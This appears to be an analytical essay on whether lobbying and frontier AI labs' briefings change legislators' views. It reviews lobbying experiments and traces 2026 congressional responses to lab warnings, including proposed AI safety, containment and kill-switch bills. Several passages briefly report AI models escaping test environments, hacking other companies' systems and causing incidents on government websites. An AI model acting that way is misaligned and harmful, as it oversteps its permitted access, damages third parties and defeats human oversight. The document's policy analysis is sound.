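| Veterans' bills, in person, 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| College funding, email, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| College funding, email and post, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Student aid, email, 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0 (no tweets in either group) |

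None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The estimates account for some bills being more popular than others, and the intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues report.

The experiment on veterans' bills is the most informative, because the lobbyist met legislators in person and many legislators cosponsored bills even without being lobbied. He might have raised support from 16% to 19%, but probably not by much more. The Twitter experiments rule out less than they seem to, because so few legislators tweeted. An increase of 1.3 points, the top of the first interval for college funding, would have raised the number who tweeted by almost half. We can learn very little from the 2018 experiment, because even if the email had persuaded 2% of its readers to tweet, there would have been about a one in seven chance of no tweets from a group of 96.

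All four experiments began after the bills were drafted, and the lobbyists offered research but no labor. The experiments therefore test whether information persuades legislators, but they barely test Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help allies draft and advance bills. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may matter more during drafting.

They also describe two earlier experiments. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill. Grose and colleagues found that lobbyists could win legislators' public support by taking the legislators' staff to dinner, but not by making their case in the capitol building. Because the meetings in the capitol failed, the lobbyists' information probably doesn't explain why the dinners worked.

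### Briefings from a legislative staffer

In the Southern experiment, a second person gave the same research to other legislators. He was a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in the subject. Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills he was due to brief them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that the research could persuade legislators when it came from a staffer.

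Their adjusted figures support this only weakly. By chance, two popular bills came up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this reduces his estimated effect to 4.0 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.1. On this evidence alone, he may have had no effect, and may have done no better than the lobbyist.

Better evidence comes from the same legislature a year earlier. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working there as the caucus's intern and briefing 76 legislators one at a time. He, too, drew four of 16 veterans' bills at random for each legislator, which gave him 304 briefed legislator-bill pairs to compare with 912 unbriefed ones. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 points (interval 1.1 to 9.6). The cosponsorship rate was therefore about 40% lower without a briefing.

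The briefings worked best on legislators who were already likely to agree. Zelizer measured likely agreement by how often a legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. At the average level of agreement, a briefing raised support from 5.1% to 10.7%, but at low levels it made little difference. This fits the signaling theories, in which listeners believe speakers whose goals are similar to their own. So even neutral information mostly moved legislators in the direction they were already leaning.

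One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings criticized. Briefed legislators were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor that bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, although the first difference could easily be due to chance. Zelizer warns against drawing strong conclusions from one bill that he singled out afterwards. But a lobbyist who wanted the bill to pass would have had little reason to mention the error, and legislators presumably know this.

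The most natural explanation for why staff information might work better is that the lobbyist was known for wanting more help for veterans, while the staffer told legislators that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills. A legislator who expects a lobbyist to recommend all 16 bills learns little when the lobbyist recommends four.

But the comparison is between one staffer and one lobbyist, so the difference in results may come from their personalities rather than their jobs. Camp and colleagues say their staffer was the one from the earlier experiment. That would make him Zelizer himself, and a researcher who designed the briefings may be unusually good at giving them. The subject may also have mattered, because members had few other places to learn about these bills. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee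 on veterans' affairs. Members of Congress, by contrast, can ask many lobbyists about AI.

Zelizer also found that, on bills that reached the floor, legislators became more supportive when only the colleague who shared their office suite had received a briefing. Across all the bills, this indirect effect was nearly 80% as large as the effect of a direct briefing. If AI briefings have similar indirect effects, a list of the offices a lab had visited would understate how many legislators it had reached.

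### What congressional staff believe about voters

Lobbyists also tell legislators what voters want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) tested how well congressional offices already know this. In August 2016 they surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who sift the information an office receives and advise the member how to vote. They received 101 responses from 91 offices, a rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the responses but employed only 43% of these staff.

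The staffers estimated what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared their answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. The guesses were far off. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, but 91% of staffers underestimated it, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staffers with more experience were no more accurate.

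Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions, environmental groups and other mass-membership groups made larger errors about voters' opinions. This does not show that the groups misled them, because staffers also tended to assume that voters shared their own opinions. A conservative staffer may both listen to the Chamber of Commerce and underestimate support for a higher minimum wage. Nearly all the business groups in the survey were conservative and the mass-membership groups were liberal, so the researchers could not separate the effect of business from that of ideology.

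The survey included two experiments meant to give better evidence of cause and effect. The first tested whether groups that had donated to a legislator's campaign had given the legislator's staffers "a new perspective" on a policy in the past year, which staffers might not answer honestly if asked directly. All of them saw a list of people, such as a business representative or a staffer from the other party, and reported only how many had given them a new perspective. For half of them, the list also included a donor group. They counted 3.30 items on average, compared with 2.84 for the rest, which implies that about 45% would have picked the donor group.

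That estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 27 percentage points and a 95% interval from just below zero to nearly 100%. A new perspective is not necessarily a change of position, and the staffers may have been responding to the group's information rather than its money. The experiment also can't show how many staffers would have chosen a conversation with a business representative, the item closest to a lab's briefing, because that item was on everyone's list.

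In the second experiment, staffers imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staffers thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit group. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even though only 17 to 36 staffers saw each version. The letters' effect on the advice staffers would give their bosses was less clear.

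Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues show that companies may be able to influence what a legislator's office thinks its voters want. Their study did not cover AI or measure staff members' own views of the policies. A staffer could wrongly think that voters don't care about AI risk and still worry about it herself.

### Lobbying and district opinion

Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, find that on most issues lobbying does not pull legislators away from their districts, as we might expect it to if companies distort what legislators know about voters. They studied lobbying in Congress on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. They estimated each district's opinion on each issue from surveys, and estimated how conservative lobbying groups were from the groups' public positions on bills.

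Legislators from more conservative districts tended to hear from more conservative groups. When a district was one standard deviation further to the right on an issue, the groups lobbying its representative were about a quarter of a standard deviation more conservative. When only changes in district opinion during the same legislator's time in office were counted, the figure fell to a tenth of a standard deviation and was only marginally significant. These estimates exclude trade because the parties' positions on it changed during the period.

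This pattern fits theories in which lobbyists help allies or inform sympathetic legislators, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mainly buy opponents' votes. But lobbyists don't have to disclose whom they meet, so Serlin and You inferred contact from lobbyists' own campaign donations. Because people tend to donate to politicians they agree with, the data could miss meetings in which a lobbyist tried to persuade an opponent, and overstate the share of lobbying aimed at allies.

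They also estimated how much lobbying changes votes, after allowing for each legislator's ideology. Their largest estimate, for health care, implies that doubling the number of groups lobbying a legislator for a bill makes her about 1.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The estimate for the environment is half as large, and the one for immigration can't be distinguished from zero. Lobbying that was purely a subsidy would not affect votes, so it probably also involves some persuasion or exchange.

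On trade, lobbying weakened the link between voters and their representatives. Representatives of conservative districts that favored protection heard mostly from business groups that favored free trade. AI policy might be similar. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites polls in which most Americans favor regulating AI, while many companies have asked for light regulation. Serlin and You did not study AI, though, and frontier labs don't all want the same rules.

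Serlin and You cite an experiment by Rasmussen and Otjes with elected officials in Denmark and the Netherlands. Public opinion strongly affected how the officials intended to vote, while interest groups only reinforced the positions of those already inclined to agree with them.

### Senators who repeat industry claims about AI

Research on AI itself has relied more on what legislators say in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She searched about 15 hours of testimony for recurring claims and found three that both companies and senators made: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America has to lead so that its values prevail.

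The clearest example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company's tools might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification. Blumenthal also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had called for one. Chris Coons worried that China would build its ruling party's values into AI and wanted American systems to strengthen open markets and democracy.

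Leach concludes that industry influenced how senators understood AI, but the order of the statements undermines some of her examples. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Cory Booker using the same metaphor. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third, so Booker can't have taken the metaphor from Dally's testimony. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, but two of the four executives whom Leach quotes on national values testified only at later hearings.

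Her witness counts don't agree either. She writes that 21 people testified, but also that ten of 16 participants represented industry. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies eight of them only as tech industry. Another five have a current or past industry connection, for a total of 13. The first five hearings had 17 witnesses, ten of them with an industry label, so "ten of sixteen" may be a slight miscount from before she added the sixth hearing.

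Neither total supports her statement that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry. The group of 13 includes Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who had called for a pause in AI development, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Of the eight witnesses who were plainly from the industry, three ran small companies and testified about faked election videos and audio. Frontier labs sent only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though larger companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia also sent witnesses.

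Even with perfect counts, senators' repetition of witnesses' claims would not show that the witnesses had persuaded them. Senators and their staff choose the witnesses, so a senator who already thinks AI will cure diseases can invite people who agree. Senators and witnesses may also have read the same newspapers. Some of the optimism came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had called for a pause, told the senators that AI more capable than people might be worth at least $14 quadrillion. To show that the hearings changed anyone's mind, Leach would have needed to know what the same senators thought beforehand.

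Senators' views may also come from voters. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared the timing of public discussion of AI with that of federal policymakers' messages and found that public attention tended to come first. The public influenced policymakers' attention to ethics only when it was discussing AI's economic effects, which might help explain why legislators talk so much about jobs and growth.

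### Surveys and experiments on AI

Few researchers have asked policymakers directly what they think of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reported on surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identified only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, Horowitz and Khan's survey of 690 local officials, which asked about uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery. Local officials don't write national rules for frontier labs, and the labs have less reason to brief them than to brief members of Congress.

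*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses a survey and case studies to examine how AI policy, which first appeared bipartisan, came to divide the parties in state legislatures. This is a different question from whether companies change legislators' views.

The largest experiment on AI measured whether state legislative offices paid attention to emails from an AI think tank. The think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices, according to the published abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The subjects of the stories included competition between the US and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition. To measure attention, the researchers recorded whether anyone in the office opened the linked material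 or signed up for a webinar.

Stories increased this engagement by 30% compared with a description of the organization, and expert information did about as well, according to the researchers' summary on The Living Library. Their LSE article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that economic competition and ethical harm attracted equal interest, regardless of the legislator's party. At least in state legislatures, an outside group can therefore get more attention for AI by sending stories or expert information than by describing itself. However, clicks are weak evidence of belief, and an aide may have done the clicking. The sender was also a think tank, and legislators might treat an email from OpenAI differently.

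The most recent figures for Congress come from *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), a tracker published in November that grades members on their public statements about existential risk from AI. Amram counts 42 senators in the next Congress (42%) and 120 House members (28%) who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the first grades, and Amram then checked the grades for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members.

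These counts include only what members chose to say, so they would leave out a member who worries about AI only in private and might include one who made a single speech to please voters. The tracker also came out two months after Anthropic insiders warned publicly that AI could end humanity (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Some members probably spoke up because of those warnings, and the counts don't distinguish them from members whom a lab had briefed.

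None of these surveys and experiments isolates the effect of a company's briefing on a legislator's beliefs about AI risk, and studies that do are hard to find. The experiments with lobbyists suggest that a briefing would change few public positions. But legislators had years of experience with veterans' benefits and student aid, and the research on those subjects was mostly public. Many legislators' views on AI are much less settled, and labs can tell them things they could not learn elsewhere. This could make a briefing more persuasive, or it could make legislators warier because they can't check what they hear.

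### How to test a lab's briefings

A direct test would randomly assign legislative offices to a briefing from a lab, a briefing from an independent expert, or no briefing. Researchers would ask members and their policy aides how likely they thought particular dangers were and which ones Congress should deal with first. They would ask before the briefings, a week later, and six months later. They would then track each office's bills, amendments, cosponsorships and hearing questions for a year or two.

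Measuring both legislators' beliefs and how much they work on an issue would help to distinguish subsidy from persuasion. If lobbying is mainly a subsidy, a lab's briefings should lead its allies to do more work on its issues without changing their beliefs much. If it is mainly persuasion, uncommitted legislators should move toward the lab's view. Researchers would need to record who the lab's allies were before the briefings, so that they did not mistake legislators it had persuaded for existing allies.

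The lab and the independent expert would probably say different things, so a difference between their groups could come from what was said or who said it. To separate the two, a fourth group could hear the independent expert present the lab's slides. Camp and colleagues similarly had a lobbyist and a staffer present the same research.

Congress is small for such a study. Suppose 30% of unbriefed offices rank loss of control among their top three AI concerns. If researchers split the 535 offices into three equal groups, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a briefing's effect only if it changed that share by at least about 14 percentage points. That is much larger than the effect of Zelizer's briefings. With 7,300 state offices, the minimum detectable effect would fall to about 4 points, but if only 9.6% of those offices answered the survey, as in the study of congressional staff, it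 would be about 12. Bills and cosponsorships are public for every office, so a change in legislators' work would be easier to detect than a change in their beliefs.

Zelizer's method would give researchers more data from each office. A lab could brief each office on two risks drawn at random from a list of eight, and researchers could compare the office's later work on those two with its work on the other six. They could also test for crowding out by checking whether work on other subjects fell. These comparisons would be less reliable if colleagues shared what they learned in the briefings, so offices that work closely together might have to receive the same ones.

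The hardest part of such an experiment would be getting a lab to agree to it. The college lobbyist in the Northern state needed to contact party leaders regardless of random assignment, so Camp and colleagues left those leaders out. A lab would be unlikely to let chance decide whether it spoke to the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and an experiment without the chairs would miss the legislators who matter most. The lab might agree to randomize the order of its briefings instead. If it briefed a randomly chosen half of the offices in March and the other half in September, researchers could compare the two groups over the summer, and the lab would still speak to everyone.

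## What Congress did with the labs' warnings in 2026

Nobody has run that experiment, but in 2026 the frontier labs did something similar, without a control group, when they publicly told all of Congress that their own products were becoming dangerous. If the warnings persuaded lawmakers, members with no record on AI should have started working on it, whereas a subsidy would mainly have produced more work from members who were already active.

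### Alarm in April

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. On April 16, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Many members voiced concern about Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards.

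The members feared different things. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons about fake pornography, and John McGuire about military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to allow lethal action. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

None of the eight members in that article was an original sponsor of the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act, the main House proposals that followed. That may be weak evidence of how frightened they were, because the Oversight Committee mostly investigates federal agencies, while Energy and Commerce writes technology law.

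### How Trahan came to support a bill

The clearest case of a lab's disclosure changing a legislator's position is that of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill. Trahan joined him and wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her to support the bill (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

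Trahan already knew the subject. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes her and Obernolte as prominent members of the House subcommittee on commerce, though neither held a leadership post on the full committee. Mythos seems to have changed what she was willing to support rather than her interest in technology. She also had a political reason to cite an emergency, because she was making a deal with the other party that limited the states' power. Anthropic had announced Mythos publicly, so her account doesn't show that a private briefing moved her.

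Her case also shows why sponsorship alone can't separate persuasion from subsidy. In the earlier example, a two-for-one match raised a weak ally's work on AI from 10 hours to 30 and left 90 for other issues. If the lab instead gives no help but convinces her to put three times as much weight on AI, the work on AI still rises to 30 hours, but her own staff do all of it and have only 70 hours left for other issues. Counting AI bills wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Her work on other issues would help to tell them apart, although a subsidy can also reduce that work if she switches readily between issues.

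### From the June draft to the July bills

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to control access to the most powerful new models. Donald Trump signed an order on advanced AI at the start of June. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a story excerpted by Sen. Warren's office, reported that within about a day of the order, the industry was pressing Congress harder to deal with state and local laws.

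The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft on June 4, would require outside audits and make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish their safety frameworks. For three years, it would also bar state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also includes a voluntary federal testing program and would require disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs.

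The bar on state laws drew much of the criticism. Roll Call, in a report republished by ArcaMax, said Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition among industry, civil society and labor groups, and that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, considered preemption a non-starter.

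Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors turned the draft's rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the act would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the government. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The government would also license private bodies to check the largest developers.

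*Congress moves at tech pace* says seven weeks is fast for Congress on any issue. But *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, shows that the bill had the same six sponsors as the draft. The subsidy theory would predict this much, that a few active members would produce more and that nobody new would join them at the launch.

Members were also responding to news. That July, an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Baeza Garcia (2026) adds in *House AI 'Kill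 Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could order a shutdown or restrictions.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, sought to add rules on containing models because of the same incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He and Lieu, who helps lead the House Democrats' AI task force, were already working on AI.

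A warning from AI company employees prompted at least one more bill. In July, more than 1,300 of them, including chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to their statement, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, track how far AI systems can develop their successors. This is good evidence that the statement influenced what the sponsors worked on, but it isn't evidence of what they believed before the statement.

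### The appeals of September

By early August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and executives were sending Washington rival plans for superintelligence. In the second week of September, current and former employees of both companies spoke publicly about existential risk. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk of xAI called for more government oversight.

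Trump rejected the appeals. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. In the cheap-talk model, a warning is most believable when it comes from a company that would prefer looser rules, but Trump doubted the warnings because the companies were requesting rules that could hurt them. Such doubt is consistent if the listener suspects that the company has another motive, such as burdening competitors.

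Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Senators who had already made AI proposals pressed for them again. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal testing program. They wrote that attacks by AI agents "have removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks. The attacks probably didn't change the two senators' own views, since they had proposed the program a year earlier.

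John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, promised his own kill-switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators told Stanciuc (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026) that none of these proposals would advance.

The most promising talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Thune said he had spoken to Klobuchar about a "path forward" on the night of the executives' appeals, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). They were already writing legislation together, so the appeals may have sped up their work but did not start it.

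The labs disagreed about these talks, so a senator who wanted to do what the labs asked would have had to choose between them. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were skeptical and feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill without a formal vote. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. A single objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and that federal standards also had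 to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

Trump had lunch with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and other executives the same day. They signed a voluntary commitment making each company responsible for developing its technology safely (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Johnson praised the industry's principles and promised no legislation.

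### Irritation in October

By late October, lawmakers in both parties were tired of how AI executives talked about the technology. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints that executives alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in one appearance. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in selling AI to the public. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thought the executives were too relaxed about harm and said that billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe.

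Anthropic had also damaged its credibility. Amodei attended the September meeting without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Both accounts can be true. A lab needs time to find out what happened, but officials can't tell whether it delayed disclosure to finish a careful review or because the delay was convenient.

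Anthropic then published a draft AI safety bill. It included preemption of state laws, which the company had broadly opposed, and defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills at least 50 people. After complaints, a senior Anthropic policy official withdrew parts of the draft. In the company's defense, Curi notes that Anthropic had always allowed for preemption if federal rules were rigorous, and that laws in California and other states also define catastrophes by deaths.

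The free bill text seems to have made Anthropic harder to work with, even though this is the kind of help that should matter most in the subsidy theory. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can tell what a group wants, and people in Washington were no longer sure what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI faced similar doubts. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, called its proposals vague and said its real aim was to stop states from regulating.

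### The bills on the table in December

Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a full discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff (D-CA) released the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. By then, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three bills on December 4.

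| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Beyer, Maloy |
| Who tests models | Licensed independent bodies | Independent bodies | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Government approval | Can block dangerous models | Required before every release of an advanced model | Can block dangerous models |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Not described | Yes |
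| Distinctive feature | Least prescriptive | Licensing | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, whereas the leading House proposal in June would have barred new state laws for three years. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs called her bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

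The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would cover models companies use only internally and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

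Hashim and colleagues don't report where any lab stands on the three bills. We can't infer OpenAI's position on a licensing system from its support for the Senate Commerce talks in September, or use Anthropic's October draft to determine whether the company would accept government evaluators in its offices.

Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties. Obernolte did not sponsor the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan said the two were still talking. He may have left because of the change on state laws, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

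Although the president had called the danger a hoax, the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

### Persuasion, subsidy and the alternatives

Most of the legislators who acted in 2026 had already been working on AI. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had spent four years learning from "experts, companies and researchers", and that he wasn't sure everyone in Congress had done the same. This fits Hall and Deardorff's expectation that help has the most effect on legislators who already want to act.

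But the public record would favor that conclusion even if it were wrong. Reporters quote the sponsors of bills, who are active almost by definition, while a backbencher who quietly becomes worried about AI gives them nothing to report. Some of the 42 senators in Amram's November tracker may have been converts, but there is no matching count from January 2026. Maloy might be a convert too, since she sponsored neither the June draft nor the July bill, but her statement doesn't describe her earlier views.

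The record also contains no evidence that a lab provided a subsidy by drafting or researching any part of the three December bills. Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were seeking input from experts and safety leaders, which is an open invitation for help, but he did not say who had responded. The theory is therefore about right on which lawmakers would receive help, but what help they received is mostly a guess.

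The disclosures also helped members argue for more than the labs had requested. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing out that models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Legislators know about such incidents partly because labs disclosed them. Even when labs choose what to tell Congress, they can't control which remedies legislators propose in response.

White House opposition explains the lack of votes better than either theory of lobbying. Johnson deferred to Trump, and Cruz blocked Warner's bill while working on one of his own. Warner claimed that every member he had met, from either party, wanted to act. If he was even roughly right, the warnings could have persuaded many legislators and still produced no law, because a few leaders control which bills get a vote.

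Party competition also gave members who saw AI as an election issue less reason to settle for a compromise in October. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Curi that his party should attack the AI industry's political money and go on offense to protect workers and children.

Public opinion explains lawmakers' interest in AI risk better than it explains the delay. A Gallup poll found that 97% of Americans supported regulating AI, and later polling found that a majority thought AI was bad for society. Legislators could have learned this from voters without the labs. The influence of AI incidents is harder to separate from that of the labs' information, because news of an incident often came from a lab's disclosure. Still, a member who proposes a kill switch just after a hack is probably reacting to the hack, whoever reported it.

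### Election money

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the midterms. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports the sums as of February. Leading the Future, a super PAC that gets much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed to have $125 million. Meta was funding groups with $65 million. On the other side, Anthropic had put $20 million behind a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, more than six times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

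These were early figures for money raised or promised, and final spending may differ. By then, Leading the Future's affiliates had spent more than $5.1 million on federal races. They opposed Bores, a congressional candidate who had cosponsored a state AI safety bill.

Most of the group's ads did not mention AI, so voters and legislators learned nothing about the technology from them. Election spending works by raising or lowering the chance that a legislator keeps her job, so unlike an information subsidy, it doesn't require her to believe anything the donor says. It can also affect members who never receive any of it, because a congresswoman who sees a colleague attacked may decide to avoid AI as an issue.

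If fear of this money held Congress back, members in close races should have been the most cautious, and some should have become bolder after the election. The December bills fit the second prediction. But Democrats also won the midterms, and the incidents continued, so the bills' timing could have other causes.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Congress could settle much of this if committee staff saved each version of a bill and recorded who wrote each change. Researchers could then see whether a clause came from a lab, a safety group or an aide. They can already compare Anthropic's published draft with later bills, but similar wording wouldn't prove where a clause came from. A 50-death threshold in a federal bill, for example, might come from Anthropic or from the California law that used such a definition first.

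Logs of meetings, with dates and subjects, would help show whether the labs persuaded members. Everyone in Congress could read about Mythos in April, but only some offices had a briefing on it. If uncommitted members who were briefed went on to do more on AI than similar members who were not, the briefings probably mattered. If both groups changed equally, news coverage is the better explanation. The logs would also show whether the labs spent most of their time with members such as Obernolte and Trahan, as the subsidy theory predicts.

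The change of majority will help test why bills stalled in 2026, and the test needs no new records. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, with the same president and much the same information from the labs. If the House then quickly passes a similar bill, its previous leaders were probably the main obstacle. If the bills stall again, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the Senate's 60-vote threshold or in members who were less convinced than they sounded.

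## Technology offices inside legislatures

Legislators can better judge a frontier lab's warning if their legislature employs people who understand the technology. The US Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) until 1995. A few members of both parties now want to revive the office, and Germany's parliament still has an equivalent.

### How the OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to get early notice of the good and bad effects a technology might have. The chair of any committee could request a study, on their own initiative or at the request of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The OTA's board and director could also start studies. Any other member had to persuade one of these people to request or start one.

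The board had six senators and six House members, half from each party in each chamber, plus the director, who could not vote. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate. A separate council of ten outside experts and the heads of two congressional support agencies reviewed studies when the board asked.

The office had about 200 people, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*, and also used outside consultants and contractors. Each assessment was peer reviewed and set out several policy options. Over its life the office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Its subjects included acid rain and the accuracy of polygraph tests (Moran, 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*).

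Transformer reports that some of the in-depth studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Dividing the office's final budget of $22 million by its average output of about 33 publications a year gives a similar figure, roughly $670,000 each, though a full assessment must have cost much more than a background paper.

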